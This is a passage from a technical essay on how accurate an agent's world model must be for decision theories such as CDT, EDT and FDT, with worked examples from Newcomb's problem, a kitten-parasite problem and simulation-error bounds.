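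Modellers seldom know *d*, but they may know something about how well the model predicts. The usual measure in the theory is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Take an agent outside its environment whose percepts each have a utility between 0 and 1. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the model's distribution over the next percept is within *h* of the true one. Now fix a policy. After one step, the model's distribution over histories is off by at most *h*, and each further step adds at most another *h*, so after *t* steps it is off by at most *th*. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, the expected utility of the percept at step *t* is also off by at most *th*. Over *m* steps the errors add up to at most

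h + 2h + … + mh = h × m(m + 1)/2.

With *h* = 0.01 and *m* = 10, the model's estimate of the policy's value is off by at most 0.55, out of a possible total of 10. An agent that uses this model to choose a policy loses at most twice that, or 1.1. Over 100 steps, the bound on the value error rises about ninetyfold, to 50.5 out of 100.

Results of this kind are known as simulation lemmas. The simple sum overstates the error a little, because it can count the same forecast as going wrong more than once. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which the model and the environment still agree. At least 1 − *h* of the overlap survives each step, so the error at step *t* is at most 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*. In the example, these bounds add up to 0.53 over ten steps and about 37 over a hundred. They also show that their bound is the best possible. In their worst case, the environment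 gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, while the model adds a small chance at each step of falling permanently into a state with no reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from how people train models, since sharper analysis of the error will not help.

The condition on *h* is harder to meet than it looks. Practitioners complain that errors compound badly when agents plan with learned models. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes this to the one-step error itself, which may be incompatible with what the theory requires. Training often reduces the distance between what the model predicts and what happens. If a model assigns all its probability to a ball landing one millimetre from where it does land, this distance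 is tiny. But the total variation error is 1, the maximum, because the model gives no probability to the actual landing point, and the bound then guarantees nothing. A small distance is enough only if a small displacement barely changes the value, which is not true for a ball at the edge of a table.

### Relevance depends on the decision rule

Both bounds compare the agent's values with those its own decision rule would assign if its model were accurate, so errors that matter to one rule may not matter to another. In Newcomb's problem, EDT one-boxes whenever the predictor's error rate is below 0.4995, while CDT two-boxes whatever the rate is. An EDT agent that believes the rate is 0.01 when it is really 0.4 overvalues one-boxing by $390,000, but it still one-boxes, as it would if it knew the true rate. If the agent believes the rate is 0.499 when it is really 0.5, the error of 0.001 changes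 its choice, but by EDT's calculation the mistake costs only $1,000.

A CDT agent has to get the order of events right. Suppose somebody fills the opaque box after watching the agent choose, and misreads the choice 1% of the time. A CDT agent that mistakenly thinks the box was filled beforehand will take both boxes, and it gets $979,000 less on average than it would by taking one. The same mistake doesn't harm an EDT agent, because the correlation between its choice and the contents is the same whether the box is filled before or after the choice.

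The decision rules also differ in how much error can occur without changing the choice. In the kitten problem, petting scores 1 higher than refraining under CDT, while refraining scores 5 higher than petting under EDT. So the CDT agent's choice stays the same if the error in each action's value is less than 0.5, and the EDT agent's stays the same if it is less than 2.5. A theorist who gives several rules the same model therefore needs it to be accurate in the ways relevant to each rule.

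### Where the errors fall

In *Not All Errors Matter* (September 2026), Wang, Fan and Huang tested how much a planner's success depends on the size of its model's errors and how much on where those errors occur. Their world is an 8-by-8 grid divided by a wall with one door. The agent has 60 steps to fetch a key, open the door and reach a goal, which a perfect player does in 11 to 13. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The other six describe a colour, a bit that flips at every step and the positions of two moving objects.

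The researchers built 48 models by adding random noise to the exact rules of this world, setting the noise separately for the relevant and the irrelevant numbers. They also trained seven neural networks as models. A standard planner then used each model to look a few steps ahead and scored the states it reached with the exact value function for the task.

Across all 55 models, the rank correlation between total prediction error and success was −0.25. (At −1, a model with more error would always do worse, and at 0 there would be no relation.) When the researchers counted only errors in the relevant numbers, the correlation was −0.84. Two of the models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The first had noise only in the irrelevant numbers and reached the goal 97% of the time, as often as an exact model. The second had most of its added error in the relevant numbers and reached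 the goal 37% of the time.

Small errors in the relevant numbers didn't lower the success rate either. It stayed at 97% with position noise of up to a tenth of a cell, then fell to 85% at a fifth of a cell. The planner rounds positions to the nearest cell before scoring them, which removes most small errors before they can affect a choice.

Which numbers are relevant depends on the task. In a second task in the same world, the colour shows which of two goals is active, and the inactive goal is a hazard that ends the episode. Wang and colleagues compared a model with noise in the colour and one with noise in the flipping bit. Both succeeded 97% of the time on the original task. On the new one, the noisy-colour model fell to 82% and the noisy-bit model stayed at 97%, although the noisy-colour model had the lower total error. The researchers describe this as a reversal of rankings, but it is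 more exactly a broken tie, since the two models did equally well on the first task.

The design guarantees part of the main result, because the planner uses only the six relevant numbers and errors in the others cannot affect it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions depend on decision-relevant facts by definition. The figure of −0.25 also depends on how much irrelevant noise they chose to add, since that noise accounts for most of the variation in total error. The results for the seven neural networks are less encouraging: both error measures had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so networks with more error tended to do better.

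A low average error can be misleading even when the average covers only the relevant numbers, as two of the networks show. One was trained on random movements, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. Its average errors were small, but it didn't predict that the agent would be carrying the key after reaching it. It therefore predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal. Another network, trained only on the relevant numbers, had the lowest relevant error of the seven but succeeded only 4% of the time, because its forecasts drifted into states unlike any in its training data.

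### Knowing which errors matter

Wang and colleagues knew which numbers were relevant because they had solved the task. They computed the value of the best policy from each of 16,384 states, then measured how much that value changed when they altered one number at a time. They also estimated relevance as someone without the solution would have to, by fitting a value function with the help of a learned model. This estimate put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant numbers. The resulting error measure had a correlation of −0.24 with success, so it predicted success no better than total error did.

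Knowing which errors matter requires knowing how the best action depends on the facts, and working that out is the planning problem the model was supposed to help with. Value equivalence has a similar requirement, since somebody has to say in advance which policies and scoring functions the planner will use. A theorist who invents a decision problem can solve it first and then check that the agent's model is right about the facts that affect the best action, but an agent that has only its model cannot.

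Such an agent can still use the 2*d* bound. Suppose that on its own model, action â beats every rival *b* by more than 2*d*. Then

V(â) ≥ V̂(â) − d > V̂(b) + d ≥ V(b),

so â really is best. The agent needs to know *d* but not the true values. In the ten-step example, a policy that leads by more than 1.1 on the model is the best policy in the environment too. The guarantee covers all policies at once, which matters because a search for the highest value favours policies that the model overrates.

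But because the agent doesn't know which predictions are relevant, it needs small errors in all of them, including those about colours and passing objects, to get *d* from the prediction error *h*. If the best action leads by less than 2*d*, the agent has to find out where its errors are, which requires some planning.

This blurs the distinction between a modelling error and a planning problem. Suppose an agent in the second task leaves the colour out of its model to save memory, and then walks into the hazard. The agent left the colour out because it misjudged how useful the colour would be, and judging usefulness is part of planning. But the failure also looks like a modelling error, because the model lacks a fact the agent needed.

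### Whether competence requires an accurate model

An agent can make a good decision without a good model. For example, the driver might choose the bridge by tossing a coin. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent could be reliably good at many tasks without a good model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it could, because the world is its own best model. People who disagree often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970, which supposedly proves that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues reply that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a certain kind of optimal controller acts deterministically. Even a controller that does the same thing in every state acts deterministically.

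Their own theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Somebody gives the agent a goal made of up to *n* sub-goals, to be reached in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent follows a deterministic policy, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The theorem states that the policy then determines every transition probability P to within

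√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 if the agent can handle 51 sub-goals and 0.033 if it can handle 501.

In the proof, the agent chooses between incompatible goals. For example, before trying an action 100 times, it might have to commit to either at most *k* successes or more than *k*. As *k* increases, a competent agent will switch from the second goal to the first when *k* is close to the number of successes it should expect. If it switches near 30, the action succeeds about 30% of the time.

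This shows that the agent's policy contains the information in an accurate model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. The information can also have gaps, because the bound allows large relative errors for rare transitions, and an imperfect agent may know nothing about some of them. Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents trained in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

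The theorem requires *n* to be greater than 1. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals must be met immediately after its first action, even perfect performance gives no information about the size of any transition probability. Many thought experiments in decision theory involve a single choice, so a good choice in one of them is weak evidence that the agent's model is accurate.

Two papers relax the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average and allows it to act at random. In Nayebi's tests, the agent bets for or against an event that may follow a given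 series of actions. Its regret is the share of the best possible success rate that it gives up. If an event has probability 0.6, an agent that always bets against it wins 40% of the time instead of 60%, a regret of one third. If the probability is 0.51, the same mistake produces a regret of only about 0.04. An agent with low average regret must therefore be right about events whose probability is far from 0.5, provided that the tests include enough of them, but it can still be wrong about the rest. The agent also needs memory to distinguish situations that currently look the same but call for opposite bets.

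Such bets do not reveal the probabilities. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the same bet is best on every test, although some of the probabilities differ. An agent can therefore choose perfectly while knowing only whether each probability is above or below one half. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and each of a series of lotteries with known chances of winning. The point at which it starts to prefer the lottery shows how likely it considers the event. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. Adding lotteries narrows the range of probabilities consistent with the agent's choices, much as adding policies and functions narrows the class of value-equivalent models.

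An agent must know more to handle changes in its environment than to handle changes of goal. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that knows how someone has intervened on its environment and must still perform well. A simplified case shows how the agent's choices reveal what it knows. It must guess whether a road is icy, and ice forms naturally with probability 0.2. A researcher announces that she will ice the road with probability *q* and otherwise leave it alone. The road is then icy with probability q + (1 − q) × 0.2, which reaches one half at q = 0.375. A perfect guesser switches from "clear" to "icy" as *q* rises past that point, so anyone who sees where it switches can calculate the natural probability of ice.

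Richens and Everitt combine many such interventions to recover the full causal graph and probabilities of the variables that affect the agent's utility, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may lack weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies that are nearly optimal under all these interventions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

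The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must do well under a very large set of interventions, including interventions on every variable in the environment. The best policy must depend on how the environment behaves, and the theorem does not cover a few finely balanced environments. The agent's decision also must not affect the facts that determine its utility, as a forecaster cannot affect the weather, though Richens and Everitt expect they could drop this last condition.

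An agent that can reach any goal in a fixed environment may not need this much causal knowledge. If two features of the environment always change together, it can plan well without knowing which causes the other, unless it has to cope with interventions on one of them. Even knowing the effects of every intervention doesn't tell an agent what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. In Nayebi's example, a hidden coin alone determines the next state in one environment, while in another the agent's action can reverse the result. Either action leads to each state half the time in both environments, but only in the second could a different action have changed the outcome.

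These theorems make it reasonable to infer that an agent has an accurate model if it succeeds at a wide range of tasks. They don't justify inferring a bad model from bad results, because, as Richens and colleagues point out, an agent might learn a good model and still fail by planning badly. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that acts nearly optimally according to its own model, whether or not that model is accurate. Their method then recovers the agent's model instead of the real environment. To infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, they have to assume that it plans well, just as decision theorists who judge an agent's planning have to assume that its beliefs are right.

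The 2025 theorem also assumes that the environment responds only to its current state and the agent's action. This assumption fits Alexei playing his video game, but it excludes any predictor that has studied the agent. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a competent agent must have accurate beliefs about its own future actions, which are the other part of Everitt and colleagues' environment model.

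## Models that predict alike but recommend different actions

Two environment models can give the same probability to everything an agent might do and observe, and yet a CDT agent may one-box on one of them and two-box on the other. Everitt and colleagues show how to construct such a pair. Take any model μ with several hidden states, and add up the probability of each history over all of them. The result is a model μ′ with a single hidden state, s₀:

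μ′(s₀, a₁e₁a₂e₂…) = Σₛ μ(s, a₁e₁a₂e₂…).

The models μ and μ′ assign the same probability to each action after any history, and to each percept after any history and action. The only difference is that some of the uncertainty in μ is about a fact the agent cannot see, while all the uncertainty in μ′ is chance in how the environment responds.

Both forms of EDT use only the probabilities of actions and percepts, so merging the hidden states does not affect them. CDT weights each hidden state by its probability before the action. When there is only one state, its probability is 1 whatever the agent does. P(e | do(a)) then equals P(e | a), which is what action-evidential EDT uses. Merging therefore changes CDT's recommendation wherever it used to differ from that of action-evidential EDT. CDT can still differ from policy-evidential EDT, which also counts the agent's later actions as evidence.

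### Newcomb's problem with one hidden state

In the version of Newcomb's problem used earlier, with an error rate of 0.01, the original model and the merged model both give these probabilities to what an agent does and finds:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Two-box | 0.005 | 0.495 |

A CDT agent values its actions as follows:

| | Original model | Merged model |
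|---|---|---|
| One-box | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 |
| Two-box | 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 501,000 | 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000 |

It still two-boxes on the original model and one-boxes on the merged model, which describes a world where somebody fills the box after watching the agent choose.

The models differ only in what agents would have found if they had acted differently. Half of all agents take both boxes. In the original model, the contents are already fixed, so 1% of these agents would have found a million if they had taken only the opaque box. In the merged model, 99% of them would have. Agents who did one-box and found a million make up 0.495 of the total, so the probability that one-boxing would yield a million is 0.495 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5 in the original model and 0.495 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.99 in the merged one. No record of choices and payouts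 can show which model is right, because nobody receives the payout of the action they did not take. The probabilities in the first table are compatible with any causal value for one-boxing between $495,000 and $995,000, and with any value for two-boxing between $6,000 and $506,000.

An agent that is unsure which model is right can average over them, as Stern's version of CDT allows. If it gives the merged model probability *q*, one-boxing is worth 500,000 + 490,000*q* and two-boxing is worth 501,000 − 490,000*q*. One-boxing is better when *q* exceeds 1/980, or about 0.1%. So CDT two-boxes, as is usually claimed, only if the agent is almost certain that the merged model's causal structure is wrong.

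For a CDT agent, then, an accurate model has to be right about causal structure as well as observations. Everitt and colleagues leave the modeller to decide how much uncertainty belongs in the hidden state, and say that a general principle for doing this is "still an open question". Their verdict on CDT depends on that decision, so part of the dispute over which decision theory is right is about which model to give the agent. If the modeller also merges the hidden states in the kitten problem, CDT values petting at −7 and refraining at −2, and the agent leaves the kitten alone. But if the modeller merges the states in Newcomb's problem and keeps them separate in the kitten problem, the CDT agent one-boxes and pets the kitten, the choices they count as winning.

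### Whether physics fixes the graph

One objection is that the merged model is false, because the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the box before the participant chooses. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT by asking how a predictor could work. In a realistic version, the predictor uses statistical patterns and facts about the participant, such as age and grades, to guess the choice. After the predictor has filled the box, the participant goes to another room with pencil, paper and plenty of time to think. Nothing that happens there can change the contents, so Neal recommends taking both boxes, even if the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one.

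Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, as functionalists hold, the simulation would be conscious too. A participant could not tell whether they were the simulation, whose choice causes the prediction, or the person the prediction is about. Neal says CDT would then recommend taking only one box.

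This seems a good answer in the realistic case. Anyone who believes the story about the two rooms should reject the merged model, but because of the story rather than any difference in the probabilities of actions and percepts. In the simulation case, the right graph also depends on a theory of consciousness, which most modellers would not expect to need here.

Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that the story does not specify the structure of the decision problem. If *g* is the prediction and *y* the choice, their joint probability can be written as P(g | y)P(y) or as P(y | g)P(g). If the predictor controls P(g | y), which is its accuracy, and the agent controls P(y), the agent should one-box. If the predictor instead controls P(g), and the agent picks a distribution over *y* that is the same whatever the prediction, the agent should two-box.

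Wolpert and Benford prove that these games are incompatible. If the choice is independent of the prediction and the agent might do either thing, the predictor is right about one-boxers with probability P(g = one box) and about two-boxers with probability P(g = two boxes). These probabilities add up to 1, so the predictor cannot beat chance on both groups. The conflict arises for almost any level of accuracy, and Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's problem has no answer until someone specifies which game the agent is playing.

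Neal objects that the second game ignores the predictor's skill, and that two-boxers don't need that game. A CDT agent can believe that its choice and the prediction are correlated, and still ignore the correlation when it scores its actions. In the original model, the choice matches the contents 99% of the time, and the do-operator removes the link only when scoring actions. Neal's objection refutes the claim that two-boxers must deny the predictor's accuracy. But the joint probability of choice and prediction still doesn't determine what stays fixed when the choice changes, as the merging of hidden states also illustrates. Wolpert and Benford say that they can resolve the paradox without any notion of causality, but their question about who controls which distribution serves much the same purpose as a causal graph.

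People who agree on the order of events can disagree about when the decision happens. In Neal's account, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn holds that a participant has in effect decided before the prediction, because by thinking later they only discover a view they already had. If so, the decision can influence the prediction, and a causal decision theorist has reason to one-box. Neal replies that people can reconsider and change their minds.

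### What counts as an intervention

A randomised trial, which could supply a CDT agent's model, could in principle distinguish the original model from the merged one. The original model predicts that half of the agents assigned to one-box will find a million, while the merged model predicts that 99% will. But if the predictor foresees the assignments, 99% will find a million even though their boxes were already full when they chose, and the trial will wrongly support the merged model. An agent that learned its causal beliefs from repeated play against the predictor could make the same mistake.

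A trial also needs a definition of an intervention. MacDermott and colleagues note that a causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. The problem description usually makes both obvious, but in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy with the same source code, there is more than one way to intervene on the agent's policy. One intervention changes how the code compiles on the agent's own machine and leaves the copy alone. A CDT agent that reasons with this intervention defects, as before. Another changes how the code compiles everywhere, so both players do the same thing. The agent then cooperates, because mutual cooperation is better for it than mutual defection. They call the graph for the local change physical and the graph for the general change logical, although both describe the same machines and code.

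Soares and Fallenstein criticize CDT for needing a graph with a single node for the agent's action. This need raises a related problem, because somebody has to decide which part of the machine's description counts as the action. Soares and Fallenstein expect this to be especially hard when an agent spreads itself over several machines. They call CDT "underspecified" because it doesn't explain how to construct such a graph.

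Determinism adds a further difficulty. If the past and the laws of nature determine what an agent does, then imagining a different action means imagining a different past or a violation of the laws. Adam Elga has used determinism to pose a dilemma for CDT, and Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, responds partly by treating the laws as predictors. A theorist who knows from physics that a box was full at noon still has to choose what to hold fixed when the agent imagines acting differently.

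### Reading the graph from preferences

The modeller might instead ask which causal structure the agent believes in. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) prove that an observer can infer it from the agent's preferences among interventions. Suppose a central banker is indifferent between raising the interest rate and raising it while also setting unemployment to 6%. If the banker cares about the exact level of unemployment, this indifference shows they expect the higher rate to produce 6% anyway. When an agent's preferences satisfy five axioms, there is a causal model, a probability distribution and a utility function such that the agent always prefers the intervention with the higher expected utility.

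The method can separate the two views of Newcomb's problem. For circumstances in which the opaque box is empty, we ask the agent to compare taking only that box with taking only that box while somebody adds a million dollars. An agent that thinks the contents are fixed will prefer the added million, while an agent that thinks one-boxing fills the box will be indifferent, because it expects to find a million either way.

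An agent's preferences do not always determine a unique model. If the banker doesn't care whether unemployment is 5% or 6%, models that differ on this effect fit the banker's preferences equally well. Halpern and Piermont show that the model is unique exactly when, in every circumstance the agent considers possible, only one value of each variable passes the indifference test. One of their axioms also rules out any uncertainty about the causal equations, although in Newcomb's problem a doubt of 0.1% is enough to change what CDT recommends.

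A model recovered this way shows what the agent believes, not whether the belief is accurate, since a confident one-boxer and a confident two-boxer can both satisfy the axioms. The observer must also start with a list of variables and possible interventions, so the method doesn't settle whether an agent can intervene on its copy's policy along with its own. An agent that is still deciding what to do cannot learn the causal structure from preferences it hasn't formed yet.

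### Counterfactuals about a function

Yudkowsky and Soares build the logical kind of intervention into their functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. To evaluate an action, it supposes that the function outputs that action everywhere it is computed. An accurate predictor computes something equivalent to the agent's decision, but a lesion or a parasite does not. The FDT agent therefore one-boxes, smokes and pets the kitten, like a CDT agent whose modeller merges the hidden states only when they contain a prediction.

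Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a CDT agent that has taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and is leaving with $1,000. Asked what would have happened if it had taken only one box, the agent answers that it would have left with nothing. It holds the prediction fixed, so it has to imagine a perfect predictor making a mistake. An FDT agent imagines the prediction changing along with its choice, and concludes that it would have received $1 million.

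To do this, the agent needs a graph that shows how everything else depends on the output of its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares make this graph an input to FDT, just as CDT takes a causal graph. Pearl has explained how people can learn causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. MacDermott and colleagues agree that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent could find out what it needs to know.

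One of Schwarz's main complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory* is that FDT requires the agent to suppose something mathematically impossible, namely that a function that in fact returns "one box" returns "two boxes". In ordinary mathematical reasoning, everything follows from an impossible supposition. If FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars, or a round square. The agent's probabilities might also become incoherent, because it would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out.

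Schwarz also asks whether the agent, when it supposes that its function gives a different answer in one problem, can hold the function's answers to other problems fixed. If it can't, FDT might recommend an action in one problem because of the benefits of a different action in another.

These gaps matter to the central claim for FDT, that it does better than CDT and EDT in fair problems "where the agent's beliefs are accurate". For an FDT agent, accurate beliefs include the right graph of logical dependence. There is no agreed test for whether such a graph is right, and in practice whoever poses each problem supplies the graph.

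Schwarz suggests the simpler supposition "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". This is possible, since such agents could exist, and it is close to something researchers could test. MacDermott and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigns decision rules instead of actions, and a version of CDT that uses the results to choose the best rule. This version one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because the prediction depends on the agent's rule. It still defects against an exact copy because changing one player's rule does not physically change the other's. Using the testable supposition therefore loses some of the cooperation that FDT was meant to secure.

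### Leaving the dependence to the agent

Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, argues that the agent should work out how the outcome depends on its action, rather than having the decision problem specify this. In one of his examples, the world is a computer program with no inputs that calculates the payout in Newcomb's problem. This program contains the agent's program and a predictor's program, which has different code but always gives the same output. The agent knows the world program's code and tries to prove statements such as "if I one-box, the world returns $1,000,000" and "if I two-box, the world returns $1,000". It then takes the action with the higher payout.

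Suppose the problem had instead described the world as a function of the agent's action, with the predictor's program as a fixed part. The payouts would be the same, but the agent might consider only its influence through its action and overlook the predictor. Nesov calls this "explicit dependence bias". On this view, a CDT agent goes wrong because the original model singles out one route of influence in advance.

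The proof method works only if the agent cannot prove in advance which action it will reject. If the agent is going to one-box, any statement that begins "if I two-box" is true in formal logic, whatever payout it mentions. An agent that could prove it would not two-box could therefore also prove that two-boxing pays a billion dollars. A commenter on the essay describes a safeguard in which the agent performs any action that it proves it will not perform, so a sound agent can never find such a proof.

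The approach comes from updateless decision theory, which Dai first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai's agent examines the programs that make up its world and uses its "mathematical intuition" to estimate what would follow from each possible output. Nesov acknowledges that Dai leaves this intuition unspecified. The theorist no longer has to put counterfactuals into the model, but the agent needs a way to work them out, and nobody has supplied a method that works outside simple cases.

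What the model includes also determines whether a mistake counts as a modelling error or a planning problem. Suppose an agent fails to notice that the predictor's program always gives the same output as its own. If the model includes a graph of what depends on what, the graph is wrong, and the agent has made a modelling error that the accuracy assumption excludes. If the model is only the code of the world, the agent has a perfect model, and the oversight is a planning problem.

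## The agent's beliefs about its own actions

A theorist can stipulate that an agent has accurate beliefs about kittens and parasites and leave it free to plan. It is harder to stipulate that the agent has accurate beliefs about its own actions, because its planning determines them. Everitt and colleagues include a forecast of the agent's behaviour in the environment model. The forecast's accuracy depends on the agent's decision rule, which the model was supposed to help test.

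### A forecast that fits neither agent

In the kitten problem, the model's petting rates are 0.8 for infected agents and 0.2 for healthy ones, so overall the agent predicts that it will pet the kitten with probability 0.5. This forecast is wrong for both EDT and CDT agents, because an EDT agent with this model never pets the kitten and a CDT agent always does.

The error doesn't change the CDT agent's choice, which depends only on the probability of infection before the action. The EDT agent's choice does depend on the forecast, because the agent uses the two petting rates to work out how likely infection is if it pets. Suppose that an agent that pets is infected with probability *r*, and keep the example symmetric, so that an agent that refrains is infected with probability 1 − *r*. Petting is then worth 1 − 10*r* and refraining is worth −10(1 − *r*), so the EDT agent pets if

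1 − 10r > −10(1 − r), or r < 0.55.

In the 2015 paper, *r* is 0.8. If petting raised the probability of infection from 0.5 to less than 0.55, the EDT agent would make what Everitt and colleagues call the winning move.

The figure of 0.8 may be true of the general public, most of whom follow no decision theory, but it isn't obviously true of EDT agents. Infected and healthy EDT agents with this model all refrain from petting, and they have the same beliefs and get the same pleasure from it, so it is unclear how the parasite could make them behave differently. If it has no influence on them, an EDT agent that petted a kitten by accident would be infected with probability 0.5, like any other EDT agent. With that figure, EDT recommends petting. The agent's supposed planning failure then looks like a modelling error, because the agent applies a statistic about other people to itself.

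This diagnosis depends on what causes the accidents. Suppose EDT agents almost never pet, but their hands occasionally slip, and slips are *k* times as common among infected agents as among uninfected ones. An agent that pets is then infected with probability k/(k + 1), while an agent that refrains is infected with probability about 0.5. Petting is worth 1 − 10k/(k + 1) and refraining is worth about −5, so the agent keeps refraining if *k* is greater than 1.5. In that case, the agent gives up a harmless pleasure even though its beliefs about agents like itself are correct.

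A wrong self-forecast can also mislead a CDT agent in a multi-step problem. In the version of Newcomb's problem with a contract, the agent values refusing to sign at $501,000 because it assumes the opaque box is full half the time. But a CDT agent without a contract always two-boxes, so a predictor with an error rate of 0.01 would leave the box empty 99% of the time. Refusing is actually worth 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000. At the paper's contract price of $300,000, the agent signs whichever value it uses. If the contract cost $600,000, signing would be worth $400,000, and the agent would wrongly refuse.

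It isn't clear whether an agent that wrongly predicts its own actions has made a modelling error. Everitt and colleagues say that when an agent makes a plan and later departs from it, the inconsistency is "an artifact of bad planning", because the agent wrongly anticipated its own actions. But they also put the agent's predictions of those actions in its environment model, where a false belief is a modelling error. The agent's policy specifies an action for every history, and its model gives each of those actions a probability, so the agent has two predictions of its behaviour that need not agree.

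### The tickle defence

In the early 1980s the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that EDT gives the same advice as CDT to an agent that knows itself well enough. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) explains the argument using a "tickle", a feeling that reliably indicates the agent's hidden state. Suppose the parasite works by causing a craving for kittens, which 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy agents feel, and that the people in the statistics pet a kitten only if they feel it. An agent that notices the craving is infected with probability 0.8 whether or not it goes on to pet, because petting provides no further evidence of infection. Agents with and without the craving should both pet, since petting is worth −7 and refraining −8 with the craving, and −1 and −2 without it.

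Not every parasite causes a noticeable craving, so Eells relied on a rational agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, which he thought it always has. He assumed that a hidden cause can lead a rational agent to an act only by giving it beliefs and desires that make the act look best. On this assumption, an agent that knows its beliefs and desires already has any information the act could provide. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists the key premises, including that a rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that the agent knows this and is sufficiently aware of all three.

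If the defence works, it also works in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent that knows its own desires would treat the contents of the box as independent of its choice and take both boxes. It would therefore pet the kitten but lose the million, which only replaces one failure with another by the 2015 paper's standard. Soares and Fallenstein also give a case the defence doesn't cover, in which an honest researcher asks for $100 million. Once the message has arrived, the agent knows that there is a scandal if and only if it will refuse to pay. Nothing it could learn about its desires would make its payment and the scandal independent.

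Brian Skyrms questioned whether deliberation leads to the required self-knowledge. His agent gradually leans towards whichever act looks better, and as it becomes surer of what it will do, the link between its act and the contents of the box weakens. Let *d* be the probability of a full box given one-boxing minus its probability given two-boxing. The expected payoff of one-boxing is then higher by 1,000,000*d* − 1,000 dollars. This difference is large while the agent is undecided, so the agent leans towards one-boxing. That reduces *d* until it reaches 0.001, where the two acts look equally good. The agent stops there, nearly certain that it will one-box, and never reaches the two-boxing Eells expected. In the kitten problem, the same kind of agent would stop when infection was more likely by 0.1 given petting than given not petting.

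Huttegger changes one of Skyrms's assumptions so that the link weakens as the agent deliberates, however undecided the agent remains. The link eventually becomes too weak to support one-boxing, and the agent ends up certain to two-box. Huttegger calls the result modest because EDT and CDT can still disagree when an agent doesn't expect to be fully effective. The result also relies on Eells's premise that deliberation eventually removes the link.

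That premise is doubtful if a rational agent can fail to know what it wants. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, points out that decision theory asks an agent to choose the best act according to its actual beliefs and desires. An agent could do this every time without knowing what those beliefs and desires are. Ahmed suggests that the agent would discover a hidden desire to smoke by noticing that it is deciding to smoke. But an agent that is certain it will smoke has already decided, and an agent that is only fairly confident will still regard smoking as bad news.

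The commentary then revises the smoking lesion so that the statistics fit a population of EDT agents. A gene causes cancer and also a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than do neither. Everyone else likes smoking a little and fears cancer a great deal, and nobody can tell by introspection which group they are in. Carriers therefore smoke, while the others refrain because smoking would be a sure sign of the gene. Everyone follows EDT and has correct beliefs about smokers, yet people without the gene miss out on a pleasure that would not have harmed them. The commentary's author is not fully convinced that the story is coherent, but it seems to avoid the complaint that EDT agents could never produce the statistics.

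David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if rationality includes self-knowledge. But he replied that a decision theory should also serve people with imperfect self-knowledge, because they too make choices and can ask which choice is rational. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* takes a similar approach to the smoking problem, using the same utilities and probabilities as in the kitten problem. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a shared genetic cause explained why smokers get cancer, hoping that people who believed this would keep smoking. The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 are what a convinced reader believes. EDT recommends that this reader stop smoking, and whether that is good advice does not depend on how other EDT agents behave.

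### Calibrated decision problems

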